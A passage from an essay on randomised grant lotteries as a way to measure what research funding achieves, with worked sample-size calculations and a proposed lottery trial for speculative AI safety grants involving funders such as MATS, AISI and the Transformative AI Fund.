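Stafford and colleagues calculated the best-known sample size in this literature for their trial of grants for assessing medical treatments. The trial would test whether a lottery or the usual committee picks better projects, not what effect funding has. They counted a lottery as successful if it raised benefit to patients by 0.4 of a standard deviation, which they call a moderate effect. With 90% power, the trial would need 264 funded studies, 132 chosen each way. If a fifth of applications succeed, that means 1,320 applications.

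They then estimated how long this would take. A panel that considers 30 applications three times a year, with 20 in the uncertain middle each time, contributes 60 a year. They put the total for all the funder's panels at 180 a year, so allocating the grants would take about 7.3 years. (They say the funder has three other panels, though, and four panels would supply 240 a year, which would shorten this to 5.5 years.) Research, publication, approval and adoption by the health service would take roughly another ten years, so the final results would arrive in about year 17. Stafford and colleagues think running the trial might cost about £1 million, excluding the grants themselves, which the funder would have paid for anyway.

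The trial's main comparison includes only funded projects, so it could not show what a grant adds. But the lottery half would also contain 528 proposals that lost the draw. If the evaluators tracked those applicants too, the trial could also estimate the effect of funding, although, based on New Zealand's figures, it would reliably detect only an increase in papers of about 27% or more.

The sample size also depends heavily on the assumed benefit. If the lottery and the committee differed by 0.2 of a standard deviation, the trial would need about four times as many projects, and the allocation stage alone would take 29 years.

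### Combining several funders

Stafford and colleagues conclude that funders should run such trials together. One way to do this is through RoRI's *AFIRE* programme, which runs from 2024 to the end of 2027. It designs experiments and, where feasible, carries them out at several funding organisations at once.

Evaluators can combine results from different lotteries only if funders measure the same outcomes. Stafford (2025), in *ARMA Research Evaluation SIG Drop-In Session*, set out the steps towards a standard list of outcomes. A literature review would find candidates, surveys and Delphi studies (in which experts answer questions over several rounds) would follow, and the last step would be standard measures and reporting guidelines. The candidates include application volume, project quality, diversity, applicants' and reviewers' time, and how people perceive awardees. Most of these describe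 the selection process. To measure the effect of grants, the list would also need to include the later work and careers of people who lost the draw. Stafford's definition of an experiment includes a commitment to publish whatever the outcome, which would reduce the winner's curse.

Adding applicants can't remove all the uncertainty from a pooled estimate if the effect of grants varies between funders. Suppose grants raise output by 10% on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between funders. Even if every funder measured its own effect perfectly, the average across five funders would have a standard error of 10/√5, or 4.5 points, and evaluators could reliably detect only an average effect of about 12.5% or more. They would need at least eight funders to reliably detect the 10% average. Eight modest lotteries run by different funders may therefore give a better estimate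 of the average effect than one very large lottery.

The existing lotteries differ greatly in size. On the measure of precision used earlier (winners times losers, divided by the size of the pool), the seven New Zealand rounds provide about 13 units, the five Austrian calls about 37, and a single British Academy round about 160. If evaluators simply pooled the data, the result would mostly describe the British Academy's £10,000 grants in the humanities and social sciences. It would be better to report each funder's estimate before averaging them.

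A large sample also can't correct a biased comparison. The RoRI study of early-career funding had more than 100,000 applications, but it still could not fairly compare winners and losers by looking only at those who applied again. Stafford and colleagues make a similar point with research at social media companies, where modern statistical adjustments and billions of data points have not always reproduced the results of randomised experiments.

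### Outcomes that appear early

The sample a trial needs depends heavily on which outcome the evaluators measure. In the Dutch voucher lottery, 87% of winners and 8% of losers commissioned research in the voucher period, a gap that ten firms in each group would have been enough to detect. For scientists, the equivalent outcome is whether the proposed project went ahead. Funders can measure this within two or three years, and unlike a count of papers, it excludes the researcher's other work.

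Follow-on funding is another early outcome, but the published gaps imply very different sample sizes. In the Dutch early-career competition, 26% of near wins and 10% of near misses later won a mid-career grant. Detecting that gap takes about 90 people in each group. The gap across RoRI's six funders was 20% against 18%, which takes about 6,000 in each group to detect. A funder that planned its trial around the Dutch figures might therefore miss a smaller effect and wrongly conclude that early grants don't help careers.

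The effect on research income in the British medical study would be easy to detect. Stavropoulou and Viney estimated a gain of 0.6 of a standard deviation for all grants, and detecting an effect of that size takes only about 45 people in each group. But part of the gain may be the original award, and later grants may partly be money that would otherwise have gone to other researchers, so research income is not necessarily the most valuable outcome.

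Some questions about lotteries can be answered without awarding grants at random. Stafford and colleagues describe shadow experiments, in which a panel makes the real decisions while researchers calculate what a lottery would have done with the same proposals. If a panel funds 10 of 100 fundable proposals, for example, the researchers can calculate the exact distribution of the number of women among the winners across all possible draws. This method is statistically powerful and costs little, but it can't show the effect of a grant because the panel still decides who gets the money.

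### Following researchers for longer

In 1998 Daniel Greenberg suggested in *The Lancet* that funders award money by lottery and, after "a few years", review the resulting science. A few years may be too short. The British Academy said it extended its trial to 2028 partly because its grants last up to two years, so three years of lotteries had not allowed time for a full analysis.

Longer follow-up makes a publication count only slightly more precise. If the 88 New Zealanders published about four papers a year, each had about 15 over the follow-up period, and randomness in when papers appear accounts for less than a tenth of the variation between them. The rest comes from lasting differences in productivity, so following everyone for twice as long would reduce the required sample by only about 4%.

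Waiting longer could make the effect harder to find. Suppose a grant adds one paper and nothing afterwards. After four years, that is one paper on top of 15, or about 7%. After eight years, it is one on top of 30, or about 3%, and the required sample is roughly four times as large. Waiting helps if the benefit grows, for example because the first grant leads to a new line of work, or if the outcome is a breakthrough that other scientists take years to recognise.

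A long wait also gives losers more time to win a grant. The British Academy's *BA/Leverhulme Small Research Grant Scheme Guidance 2026-2027* requires applicants, from the 2026–27 round, to sit out at least one full round before resubmitting an unsuccessful proposal. This should keep winners and losers distinct for a little longer, although many losers may eventually win a grant.

### What a wider draw pool costs

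A funder can also learn more by awarding more of its grants by lottery. Suppose it has 100 grants to award and 400 proposals, 200 of which reviewers consider worth funding.

| What the funder draws | Precision (winners × losers / pool) |
| --- | --- |
| The last 10 grants, among 20 borderline proposals | 5 |
| 50 grants, among 100 proposals, after funding the best 50 outright | 25 |
| All 100 grants, among the 200 fundable proposals | 50 |
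| All 100 grants, among all 400 proposals | 75 |

Moving from a tiebreaker to a draw among all fundable proposals makes the comparison ten times as informative. Adding the 200 proposals that reviewers thought too weak increases the information by only another 50%. But a wider draw may fund worse projects if the reviewers' scores help predict which projects will be better.

Haining Wang measured how well reviewers' scores predict citations among 10,625 machine-learning papers that the International Conference on Learning Representations rejected between 2017 and 2024. The conference publishes the scores of rejected papers, and many of these papers later appear elsewhere, so their citations are visible too. For each year, Wang took the rejected papers with the highest average scores, up to a fixed number of extra places, and compared their citations with the average expected from a random draw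 of all the rejected papers.

With extra places equal to 10% of that year's accepted papers, the papers with the best scores ranked 6.6 percentile points higher for citations than a lottery's picks would have (95% interval 4.1 to 8.7). With 1% extra places, the advantage was 10.7 points. If a funding panel's advantage over a lottery were equivalent to the 6.6 points, or about a quarter of a standard deviation, the trial Stafford and colleagues sketched would need about 670 funded projects instead of 264.

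As a rough upper estimate, a funder that awarded all its grants by lottery would lose about 6.6 points of average citation rank, and one that awarded a tenth of them that way would lose less than one point. The true loss is probably lower. Wang's lottery drew from every rejected paper, but funders usually screen out weak proposals first, and scores within a narrower pool differ less. The reviewers had also read finished papers, whereas a grant panel judges work that has not been done yet.

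Evidence from grants suggests that panels' rankings say little about which projects will do well. Gush and colleagues found no systematic sign that the Marsden panels' rankings predicted later success. Wang cites a study of 6,873 grants from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. In that study, the rankings scored 0.52 at distinguishing grants that led to a highly cited paper from the others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When stimulus money let the institute fund 165 extra R01 grants that had missed its funding line, their citation impact per million dollars did not differ significantly from that of 458 grants that had met it.

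The institute's studies probably understate how well reviewers judge proposals, because they include only funded projects and so omit most of the proposals with poor scores. The main advantage of Wang's data is that they include rejected work, but Wang could trace citations for only 69.8% of the rejected papers. The scores' advantage over a lottery ranged from 5.1 to 9.9 points under three different assumptions about the rest, so it does not depend on any one of them. The results also concern average citations and do not show whether reviewers can spot the rare paper that changes a field.

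Citations also do not show how much of the best-scoring applicants' work would have gone ahead without a grant. To find out, an evaluator would have to compare funded and unfunded applicants at every score level, which a wide draw pool would allow. A funder could limit the risk of choosing worse proposals by funding its best ones outright and awarding the remaining grants by lottery. In the example, drawing 50 grants among 100 proposals gives five times the precision of the tiebreaker and puts only half of the money at risk of a worse choice, but the effect of funding the top 50 would remain unknown.

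## What a lottery could show about speculative AI safety grants

AI safety researchers try to reduce serious risks from advanced AI, such as people losing control of it. Much of this work is speculative, meaning its chance of success is low or hard to judge in advance, and funders pay for it in the hope that a few projects will matter a great deal. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026) reports that the new fund's staff expect most grants to achieve little and an occasional "home run" to make up for the rest.

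As of December 2026, no AI safety funder appears to have chosen proposals by lottery, and nobody appears to have published a trial that randomises AI safety funding in any other way. Funders evaluate their grants through reviews of past grantees and through surveys, which leave out rejected applicants.

### Reviews of past grants

The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 small grants, totaling just under $35 million, between 2017 and its closure in August 2026. Most of its later grants concerned AI. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) looked at 23 grants from two early rounds, at least two years after the fund had made them. He searched the web and two online forums for each grantee's work and compared what he found with what he would have expected.

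| Sempere's verdict | Grants | Money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

The six grants in the last row received more than a third of the money. Sempere was at first inclined to count such cases as failures, but when he followed up on some, he found that the grantees had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. Between 48% and 74% of the grants met expectations, depending on how those six turned out.

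Neither figure measures what the grants changed. One of the successful grants went to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. His videos averaged about 20,000 views before a grant of $39,000 and 107,000 in the two years after it. But Miles also received about $12,000 a year from his viewers, and interest in AI was growing, so some of those videos and views would have come without the grant. Sempere did not look at rejected applicants, whose results could have shown how many.

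Other accounts describe only successes. *Regranting in 2026*, by the staff of the online grants platform Manifund, describes how $38,000 helped the part-time publication ChinaTalk grow to five full-time staff. But Manifund made 234 grants in 2025 alone, according to *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), and among that many, a few recipients would do very well even if the money made no difference.

In 2023, the largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), surveyed 329 people who were working on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026), by a member of the funder's staff, reports that 60% of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that her team was funding among the four most important influences on their careers. The most common answers were university groups (25%) and the careers advice charity 80,000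 Hours (20%).

The survey left out people who went through the same programmes but did not go into AI safety. Suppose every student who cares about AI risk joins a university group, and all of them would have entered the field anyway. Everyone in the field could then name the group as an influence, even though it had brought in nobody new. The respondents may be right about what mattered to them, but a funder needs to know how many similar students with no group to join also entered the field.

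### Follow-ups of training programmes

*Do AI safety talent programmes work* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) reports that funders have also spent at least $70 million on programmes that train people for AI safety work. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist, audited 17 of them. None had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other control group, and only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their results.

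She considers MATS one of the most transparent. The fellowship pairs junior researchers with experienced mentors for 12 weeks, and *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* reports that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security. In its 2024 survey, *MATS alumni impact analysis*, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme, and 10% said it had appeared more than six months sooner. Thomas-Walters points out that only 46% of alumni replied, and that 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend. People that keen might well have entered the field without the programme.

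A newer survey by MATS (2026) has the same weakness. It received 123 replies from alumni in late 2025, and MATS warns that successful people were more likely to answer. The breakdown by cohort is also hard to believe. For one group of 18 alumni, MATS lists 94% as working at AI safety organisations and 100% at frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced models. Either the two categories overlap almost completely or the data contain a coding error.

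These programmes score their applicants and reject most of them, so Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who scored just above and just below the cutoff. She would check whether they were working full-time on AI safety 18 months later, which is usually visible on public profiles. A single programme is too small for this, with 12 to 60 participants in her examples, so she would pool several.

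MATS's data suggest that scores near the cutoff are noisy. Information from the application explained only 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings in three cohorts. A coding test predicted who got in but had almost no relationship with mentors' later ratings. These figures cover only admitted applicants, so they probably understate how well the applications would separate strong applicants from weak ones in the whole pool.

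A reader commenting on the audit suggested randomising admission among the best applicants for a single MATS intake. This seems to be the closest anyone has come to publicly proposing an AI safety funding lottery. Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, objected that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking) may be only a few years away, so every intake counts. He added that mentors volunteer their time and choose their own fellows, and that the most valuable results take six to 18 months to appear. Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving had conducted several detailed investigations of MATS, though it has not published them.

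### Whether there are enough fundable proposals

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, runs the largest recent open competition with published numbers, the Alignment Project. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the project received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. Staff shortlisted 101 for full proposals, and the project funded 60 of those, with £27 million available in total. An earlier AISI scheme, which funded work on the safety of AI's wider effects on society, drew more than 300 applications. Reviewers shortlisted 82, and AISI funded 20.

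The table shows how informative these competitions would have been if the funder had drawn winners at random from the shortlist. It uses the same measure of precision as before (winners times losers, divided by the size of the pool). For MATS, the pool is everyone who received an offer or a place on the waiting list.

| Competition | Applications | Pool | Winners | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
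| Alignment Project | 800+ | 101 | 60 | 24 |
| AISI's earlier scheme | 300+ | 82 | 20 | 15 |
| MATS, summer 2026 | about 2,200 | 183 | 120 | 41 |
| A draw of 200 from 400 | | 400 | 200 | 100 |

No single competition comes close to the last row. The first two figures are also optimistic, because reviewers may have judged some shortlisted proposals not worth funding after reading them in full. A funder could widen the pool by shortlisting more proposals. Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, reviewed experiments on peer review and concluded that it works better for removing weak submissions than for ranking strong ones. That supports using reviewers to decide who enters a draw, but a funder still would not know how many of the 800 applicants would pass.

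A lottery also needs more fundable proposals than the funder can pay for, but some AI safety funders have more money than their staff can grant. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a manager at Coefficient Giving writes that the organization expects to give about $1 billion to AI projects in 2026 and lacks the staff to investigate them. When it hires one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars usually go unspent for another year. A funder in that position would have no good reason to turn down 200 proposals it considered worth funding.

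A funder could instead use a lottery to decide which applications its staff investigate. Suppose 1,000 people apply and the staff have time to investigate 400, chosen at random. If they fund half of the 400, comparing all 400 with the other 600 gives a precision of 60, after correcting for dilution as in lotteries held before peer review. If they fund only one in five, the precision falls to about 10. This method works well for a funder that can quickly reject hopeless applications before the draw.

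A funder with enough money for everyone could also randomise when it pays them, giving 200 people their grants now and the other 200 theirs a year later. That would show only what the money does in its first year.

Small funders are short of money. The Transformative AI Fund, which replaced the Long-Term Future Fund, started with about $1 million, and its staff believe the field could use several times as much.

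### A trial with 400 proposals

Suppose a funder, or several together, has 400 fundable proposals from individual researchers and money for 200.

1. Reviewers remove proposals that are too weak and, separately, any that could do serious harm.
2. The funder publishes the main outcome and the planned analysis.
3. It draws 200 winners and pays them for up to a year.
4. Two years after the draw, someone who does not know who won checks which of the 400 people are still working on AI safety.

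The check will take place a year after the grants end, so nobody will count as working in the field just because a grant is still paying them.

Nobody knows what share of fundable but rejected applicants stay in the field. Assume that it is 40%, and that a grant raises it to 55%. The formula used earlier for breakthroughs gives the number needed in each group:

n = 7.85 × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.15² = 170

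With 200 people in each group, the trial has about an 86% chance of detecting this effect. It could lose track of 30 people in each group and still have an 80% chance. The smallest rise it could reliably detect is 14 points, from 40% to 54%. If the result were exactly 55% against 40%, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 5 to 25 points. The funder would know that the grants kept people in the field, but not whether they kept one extra person for every four grants or one for every 20.

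The cost of the trial depends on the size of the grants. The Long-Term Future Fund's grants averaged about $43,000, so 200 of them would cost $8.5 million. At the Alignment Project's average of about £450,000, 200 grants would cost £90 million. The funder would have spent this money on grants anyway, so the trial itself adds only the cost of the follow-up, plus whatever the funder loses by not choosing the 200 proposals its reviewers liked best.

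The same trial would miss a doubling of rare breakthroughs from 1% to 2%, because detecting that takes about 2,300 winners and as many losers. Comparing how widely the two groups' results vary might reveal an effect sooner, and a lottery would remove the problem in Austria's high-risk programme, whose applicants varied more to begin with. But a few extreme results affect the spread even more than the average, so 400 people are too few for this comparison too.

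### What each outcome would miss

The table lists several outcomes that an evaluator could measure for the 400 people. For each, it gives an assumed rate among the lottery's losers and the smallest difference that the trial could reliably detect.

| Outcome | Smallest detectable difference |
| --- | --- |
| Still working on AI safety after two years | 40% against 54% |
| Won a later grant | 20% against 32% |
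| Number of papers | about 25% more |
| An AI developer uses the work | 3% against 10% |
| Blind expert rating | 0.28 of a standard deviation |

The figure for papers assumes that output varies as much as it did among the New Zealand researchers.

Whether grantees stay in the field is easy to check, and most of their plans depend on it. But this measure doesn't distinguish brilliant researchers from mediocre ones, and it counts against a grant that usefully showed someone they were not suited to the work. It also means something different for established academics. The Alignment Project's grantees include economics professors at Yale and MIT, who will have jobs with or without the grant. For them, an evaluator would have to check whether they were still working on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) after the money ran out.

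Funders have later funding in their own records, but it can fall when a grantee succeeds, because someone hired by an AI company no longer needs grants. In the MATS survey, only 3 of the 15 respondents from one cohort had received later funding, although all 15 were listed as working at AI safety organisations. AI safety also has few funders, who often know each other's choices, so a past award may influence later funding decisions more than it would in other fields.

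Counting papers would miss much of what these grants pay for, such as policy advice, software, courses and new organisations. Sempere's hard-to-find grantees would score zero on that measure. Some researchers also keep results private because publishing them could help someone build a more dangerous system.

**Use by AI developers** is the closest of the five to making AI safer. Anthropic, for instance, reports that its research fellows' work was a key part of the safeguards for one class of its models. But developers keep much of their safety work secret, so an evaluator would have to rely on what they chose to disclose, and they know most about the work of people they fund themselves. Use would also be rare, and detecting a doubling in the share of people whose work is used, from 3% to 6%, would take about 750 people in each group. This measure would also leave out research meant to inform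 governments.

**Blind expert ratings** can cover any kind of output and account for its quality. Each person would submit their best piece of work from the two years, and experts would score it without knowing who had won. The evaluator would have to remove acknowledgements, which name funders, and give the lowest score to people with nothing to submit, because leaving them out would repeat the error of comparing only those who stayed. The field is so small that some raters would recognise the work anyway.

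Ratings are also noisy. If half of the variation in scores came from the raters rather than the work, the smallest difference in true quality the trial could detect would be about 0.4 standard deviations. Asking for separate scores on rigour, originality and importance might not help much. MATS found that a single overall impression accounted for 60 to 70% of the variation in its mentors' ratings on four qualities, a pattern known as the halo effect.

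If the five outcomes were unrelated, testing each at the usual 5% threshold would give a useless grant about a 23% chance of appearing to work on at least one of them. A 1% threshold for each would avoid this, but would cut the chance of detecting the rise from 40% to 55% from 86% to 68%. A better approach is to choose one main outcome in advance and treat the rest as supporting evidence. For grants to individuals, the best candidate is staying in the field, since the evaluator can check it for everybody.

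### When losers find other money

AI safety funders expect far more money soon. The figures in *AI safety funder bulletin* add up to about $550 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion expected in 2026, with some double counting because funders give to each other. Losing applicants are also becoming easier for other funders to find. According to *Closing the LTFF* (2026), the Long-Term Future Fund's managers sent almost all its applications to Lightcone Commons when the fund closed. Several donors there choose from the same pool of proposals.

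The table shows how much the difference between the groups would shrink if other donors gave grants to the losers, assuming that a grant raises the share who stay from 40% to 55%, whoever pays for it.

| Losers who find an equivalent grant | Difference between the groups | Chance of detecting it with 400 people | People needed in each group for 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 15 points | 86% | 170 |
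| 20% | 12 points | 68% | 270 |
| 40% | 9 points | 44% | 480 |
| 60% | 6 points | 22% | 1,100 |

At 40%, which seems plausible in a field with this much new money, the trial would be more likely to miss the effect than to find it. The correction used for a fuzzy cutoff would correct the size of the estimate but wouldn't make it more precise.

A shared pool such as Lightcone Commons would at least make it easy to record the losers' other grants. A funder could also run the trial on grants that others rarely make, such as a first $25,000 for an individual with no track record. Staff of the Transformative AI Fund say that many large institutions don't make grants of that size. A small difference between winners and losers would be useful to the funder even if it arose only because other donors funded the losers. If most of the people it turns down get the money anyway, its own grants add little,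 and it should look for applicants whom nobody else will fund.

Asking other donors not to fund applicants who lose the lottery would make the trial more precise, but it would harm good projects.

### When winners affect losers

The people in this trial would read the same papers, attend the same events and often apply for the same jobs. If a winner released a useful tool, the losers would benefit too. Anthropic's fellows, for example, released software for tracing how a language model arrives at its output, and anyone can now use it.

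Winners can affect losers by hiring them as well as by sharing ideas. MATS alumni have founded several organisations, including Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. Suppose that 80 people in each group of 200 would stay in the field without grants. With grants, 110 winners stay, and some of them found organisations that hire 20 losers who would otherwise have left. The trial then finds 110 winners and 100 losers still in the field, a gap of five percentage points, although the grants kept 50 extra people in the field.

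The trial can also overstate the effect on the field. Suppose there are exactly 160 jobs for these 400 people, and the grants help winners get them. If 95 winners and 65 losers end up with jobs, the trial shows the full 15-point gap, but the field has gained no one. Thomas-Walters makes the same point about training programmes, arguing that a placement adds someone to the field only if that person would not have got there anyway and the employer would not have found somebody equally good. She cites an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety research programmes in 2026, so junior jobs may well be scarce.

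Randomising whole cities or universities would capture these effects, but too few have enough AI safety researchers. It would be easier to survey employers. When an organisation hires someone from the trial, the evaluator could ask the hiring manager whom they would have hired otherwise, a one-question survey that Thomas-Walters suggests. If most managers had an equally good second choice, the gap mostly reflects jobs moving from one candidate to another. The answers would be opinions, but they would come from people who had just compared the candidates.

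### Papers written with AI, and research that could do harm

AI tools let researchers write papers much faster than they could a few years ago, so paper counts from 2027 will not be comparable with those from 2022. A lottery handles this better than most methods because winners and losers have access to the same tools at the same time. If the tools double everybody's output, the ratio between the groups stays the same.

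Two problems remain. Researchers differ in how much they use AI tools, which would make output vary more between people. If the standard deviation grew by half, the trial would need 2.25 times as many people to detect the same rise in papers. Grants may also pay for the tools. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the scheme offers credits for cloud computing and AI models. Winners could then publish more only because they could afford more AI. That is a real effect of the grant, but a funder may not value such extra papers much. Rating each person's best piece of work would handle both problems better than counting papers.

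Some safety research can also cause harm. To test whether a company can remove dangerous knowledge from a model, researchers must collect questions about that knowledge, and studies of how models deceive people could help someone build a deceptive one. Reviewers who judge only quality could let such a proposal into the draw, so the funder needs a separate check for harm that can exclude even excellent proposals. With that check in place, the draw adds no danger, because the funder would have been willing to support any of the 400 proposals if it had had the money.

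However, the trial could not show that the check had worked. Even if none of the 200 winners caused serious harm, the true rate could be as high as 1.5%, or 15 in every 1,000 grants, by the usual rule of dividing three by the number of cases.

The evaluator also needs to define "staying in the field" carefully. A winner who takes a job making an AI company's models more capable has not stayed in AI safety, even if the company also employs many safety researchers. The evaluator should classify people by what they work on, not by their employer, and decide doubtful cases before learning who won.

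### Whether the answer would come in time

If a funder opened a call in early 2027 and drew the winners that summer, it would have the main result in the second half of 2029. Kidd and others in the field expect artificial general intelligence within a few years. If they are right, the result could arrive after the decisions it was meant to improve. One of Kidd's critics suggested following people for even longer, three to five years.

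The trial would not delay any grants, since winners would be paid on the same day as in an ordinary round. Kidd thinks letting chance pick some winners could still do harm, because a slightly weaker fellow may waste the time of one of the few excellent mentors. That argument is stronger for MATS than for a fund that supports people working alone, whose grants take up nobody else's time.

After six months the evaluator would also know whether each of the 400 projects had started, a measure that captured most of the effect in the Dutch voucher lottery. If 90% of the losers had started their projects anyway, the funder would have most of the information it needed by the end of 2027.

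In reply to the argument about urgency, Thomas-Walters says her cutoff study needs no new intake. The scores already exist and the outcomes are on public profiles, so an evaluator could have results within months. Funders could use the cutoff study now and run a more precise lottery later. One reader warned that an organisation could run the comparison privately and release it only if the result was flattering, so programmes should publish their plans before looking at the data.

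Rapid AI progress may make a lottery's results out of date. AI systems already do a growing share of research, so a grant that would mostly buy a person's time in 2027 might mostly buy computing power in 2030, and its effect could be quite different. Repeating a small lottery every year would show whether the effect was changing, though each year's estimate would be rough.

### Why a clean result would not show that risk fell

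Even if the trial went perfectly and found that grants kept 30 more people in AI safety, this would make a catastrophe less likely only if several other things were true. Those people would have to produce correct results that they would not have produced without the grants, and that nobody else would have produced soon afterwards. Companies or governments would then have to act on the results, and the change would have to matter for the systems that are dangerous. The trial would provide evidence about the first of these steps and perhaps, through the expert ratings, about whether the results were correct.

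Even widespread use of a piece of research does not show that it helped. Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to steer its behaviour. A commenter on Thomas-Walters's audit notes that AI safety researchers seriously disagree about whether this technique has been good or bad for safety. It makes models better behaved, but it also makes them more useful, which may have sped up the race to build stronger ones. A trial that counted the technique's adoption as a success would have assumed that it was good for safety.

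A lottery also cannot directly measure whether grants reduce the risk of catastrophe, because winners and losers live in the same world and face the same risk. To assess that effect, an evaluator has to combine the trial's estimate with judgements about the later links in the causal chain, and reasonable people's judgements may differ by a factor of ten or more.

A null result from a lottery would tell a funder more than a positive one. If a grant does not change whether people work on the problem, what they produce or how good it is, it is hard to see how it could reduce the risk. The exception is a programme whose whole value comes from one grant in several hundred. Many people in the field believe they run such programmes. They could reasonably continue after a null result for the average grantee, but they would also have to accept that a positive result was not much evidence in their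 favour.

### Who could run it

MATS has the largest pool, and its main obstacle is that mentors insist on choosing their fellows. To preserve that choice, each mentor could name two candidates they would be equally happy to supervise, and a coin toss would decide which one got the place. With about 100 mentors in each intake, two intakes would produce the 200 winners and 200 losers of the design above. Mentors with a clear favourite could opt out. The losers could apply again, and MATS finds that returning applicants do better than first-timers, so the evaluator would have to allow for some losers joining a later intake.

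Even some supporters of the idea worry that it is unfair, because the best candidate could lose a place at a crucial point in their career. One reader of the audit proposed telling applicants the rules in advance and giving the losers a certificate saying they had qualified for the draw. This might make losing easier to accept, but the certificate would also help the losers find jobs, which would narrow the gap the trial was meant to measure.

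The Transformative AI Fund makes the right kind of grant for a trial, typically below $150,000, and plans to publish quarterly reports. It has too little money to run the trial alone, since $1 million would pay for about 23 grants of its predecessor's average size. Lightcone Commons expects to distribute $15 million to $25 million in its first round and to hold another about every three months. Its donors could set aside part of each round for a lottery among proposals just below the funding cutoff. These proposals come from organisations as well as individuals, though, and organisations need different outcome measures.

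The UK AI Security Institute has handled hundreds of applications and worked with expert reviewers, but its plans for another round are unclear. When it announced the 60 grants, it said applications for the next round would open in the summer. It now says on the scheme's page that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to run other academic grants.

In the United States, the National Science Foundation opened an Office of Metascience in 2026 to study how the agency funds research. NSF promises in *Office of Metascience (OD/OMS)* to share the office's experiments and findings publicly. In *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* (Stone, 2026), the agency's acting head lists three methods for trial: golden tickets, which let a single reviewer champion a proposal that a panel might reject; distributed review, in which applicants typically assess one another's proposals;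 and new ways of identifying novel research. All three concern how to choose projects, and lotteries are not on the list. *Science agencies need metascience units*, from the Washington think tank IFP, also recommends experiments with golden tickets, along with fast grants and short first-stage applications.

The agency could still use one of these trials to measure the effect of its grants. If reviewers gave out more golden tickets than it could afford to fund, it could choose among the ticketed proposals by lottery and track both the winners and the losers. These would be the divisive proposals that panels tend to reject, the kind that speculative AI safety funders care about.

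Some researchers doubt that the office will be free to report whatever it finds. *Researchers Skeptical of NSF Metascience Plan* (Zhang, 2026) quotes Mary Feeney, who used to run the agency's programme on the science of science, as saying the office needs to be "independent and trusted" and should not serve a political agenda. An AI safety trial would need the same independence, since a funder that has spent years and many millions on a programme has an interest in the result.

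UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, may be the most practical partner. It backs the Alignment Project, two of its agencies ran the selection for the institute's earlier grants, and it has agreed to look for joint metascience projects with the National Science Foundation.
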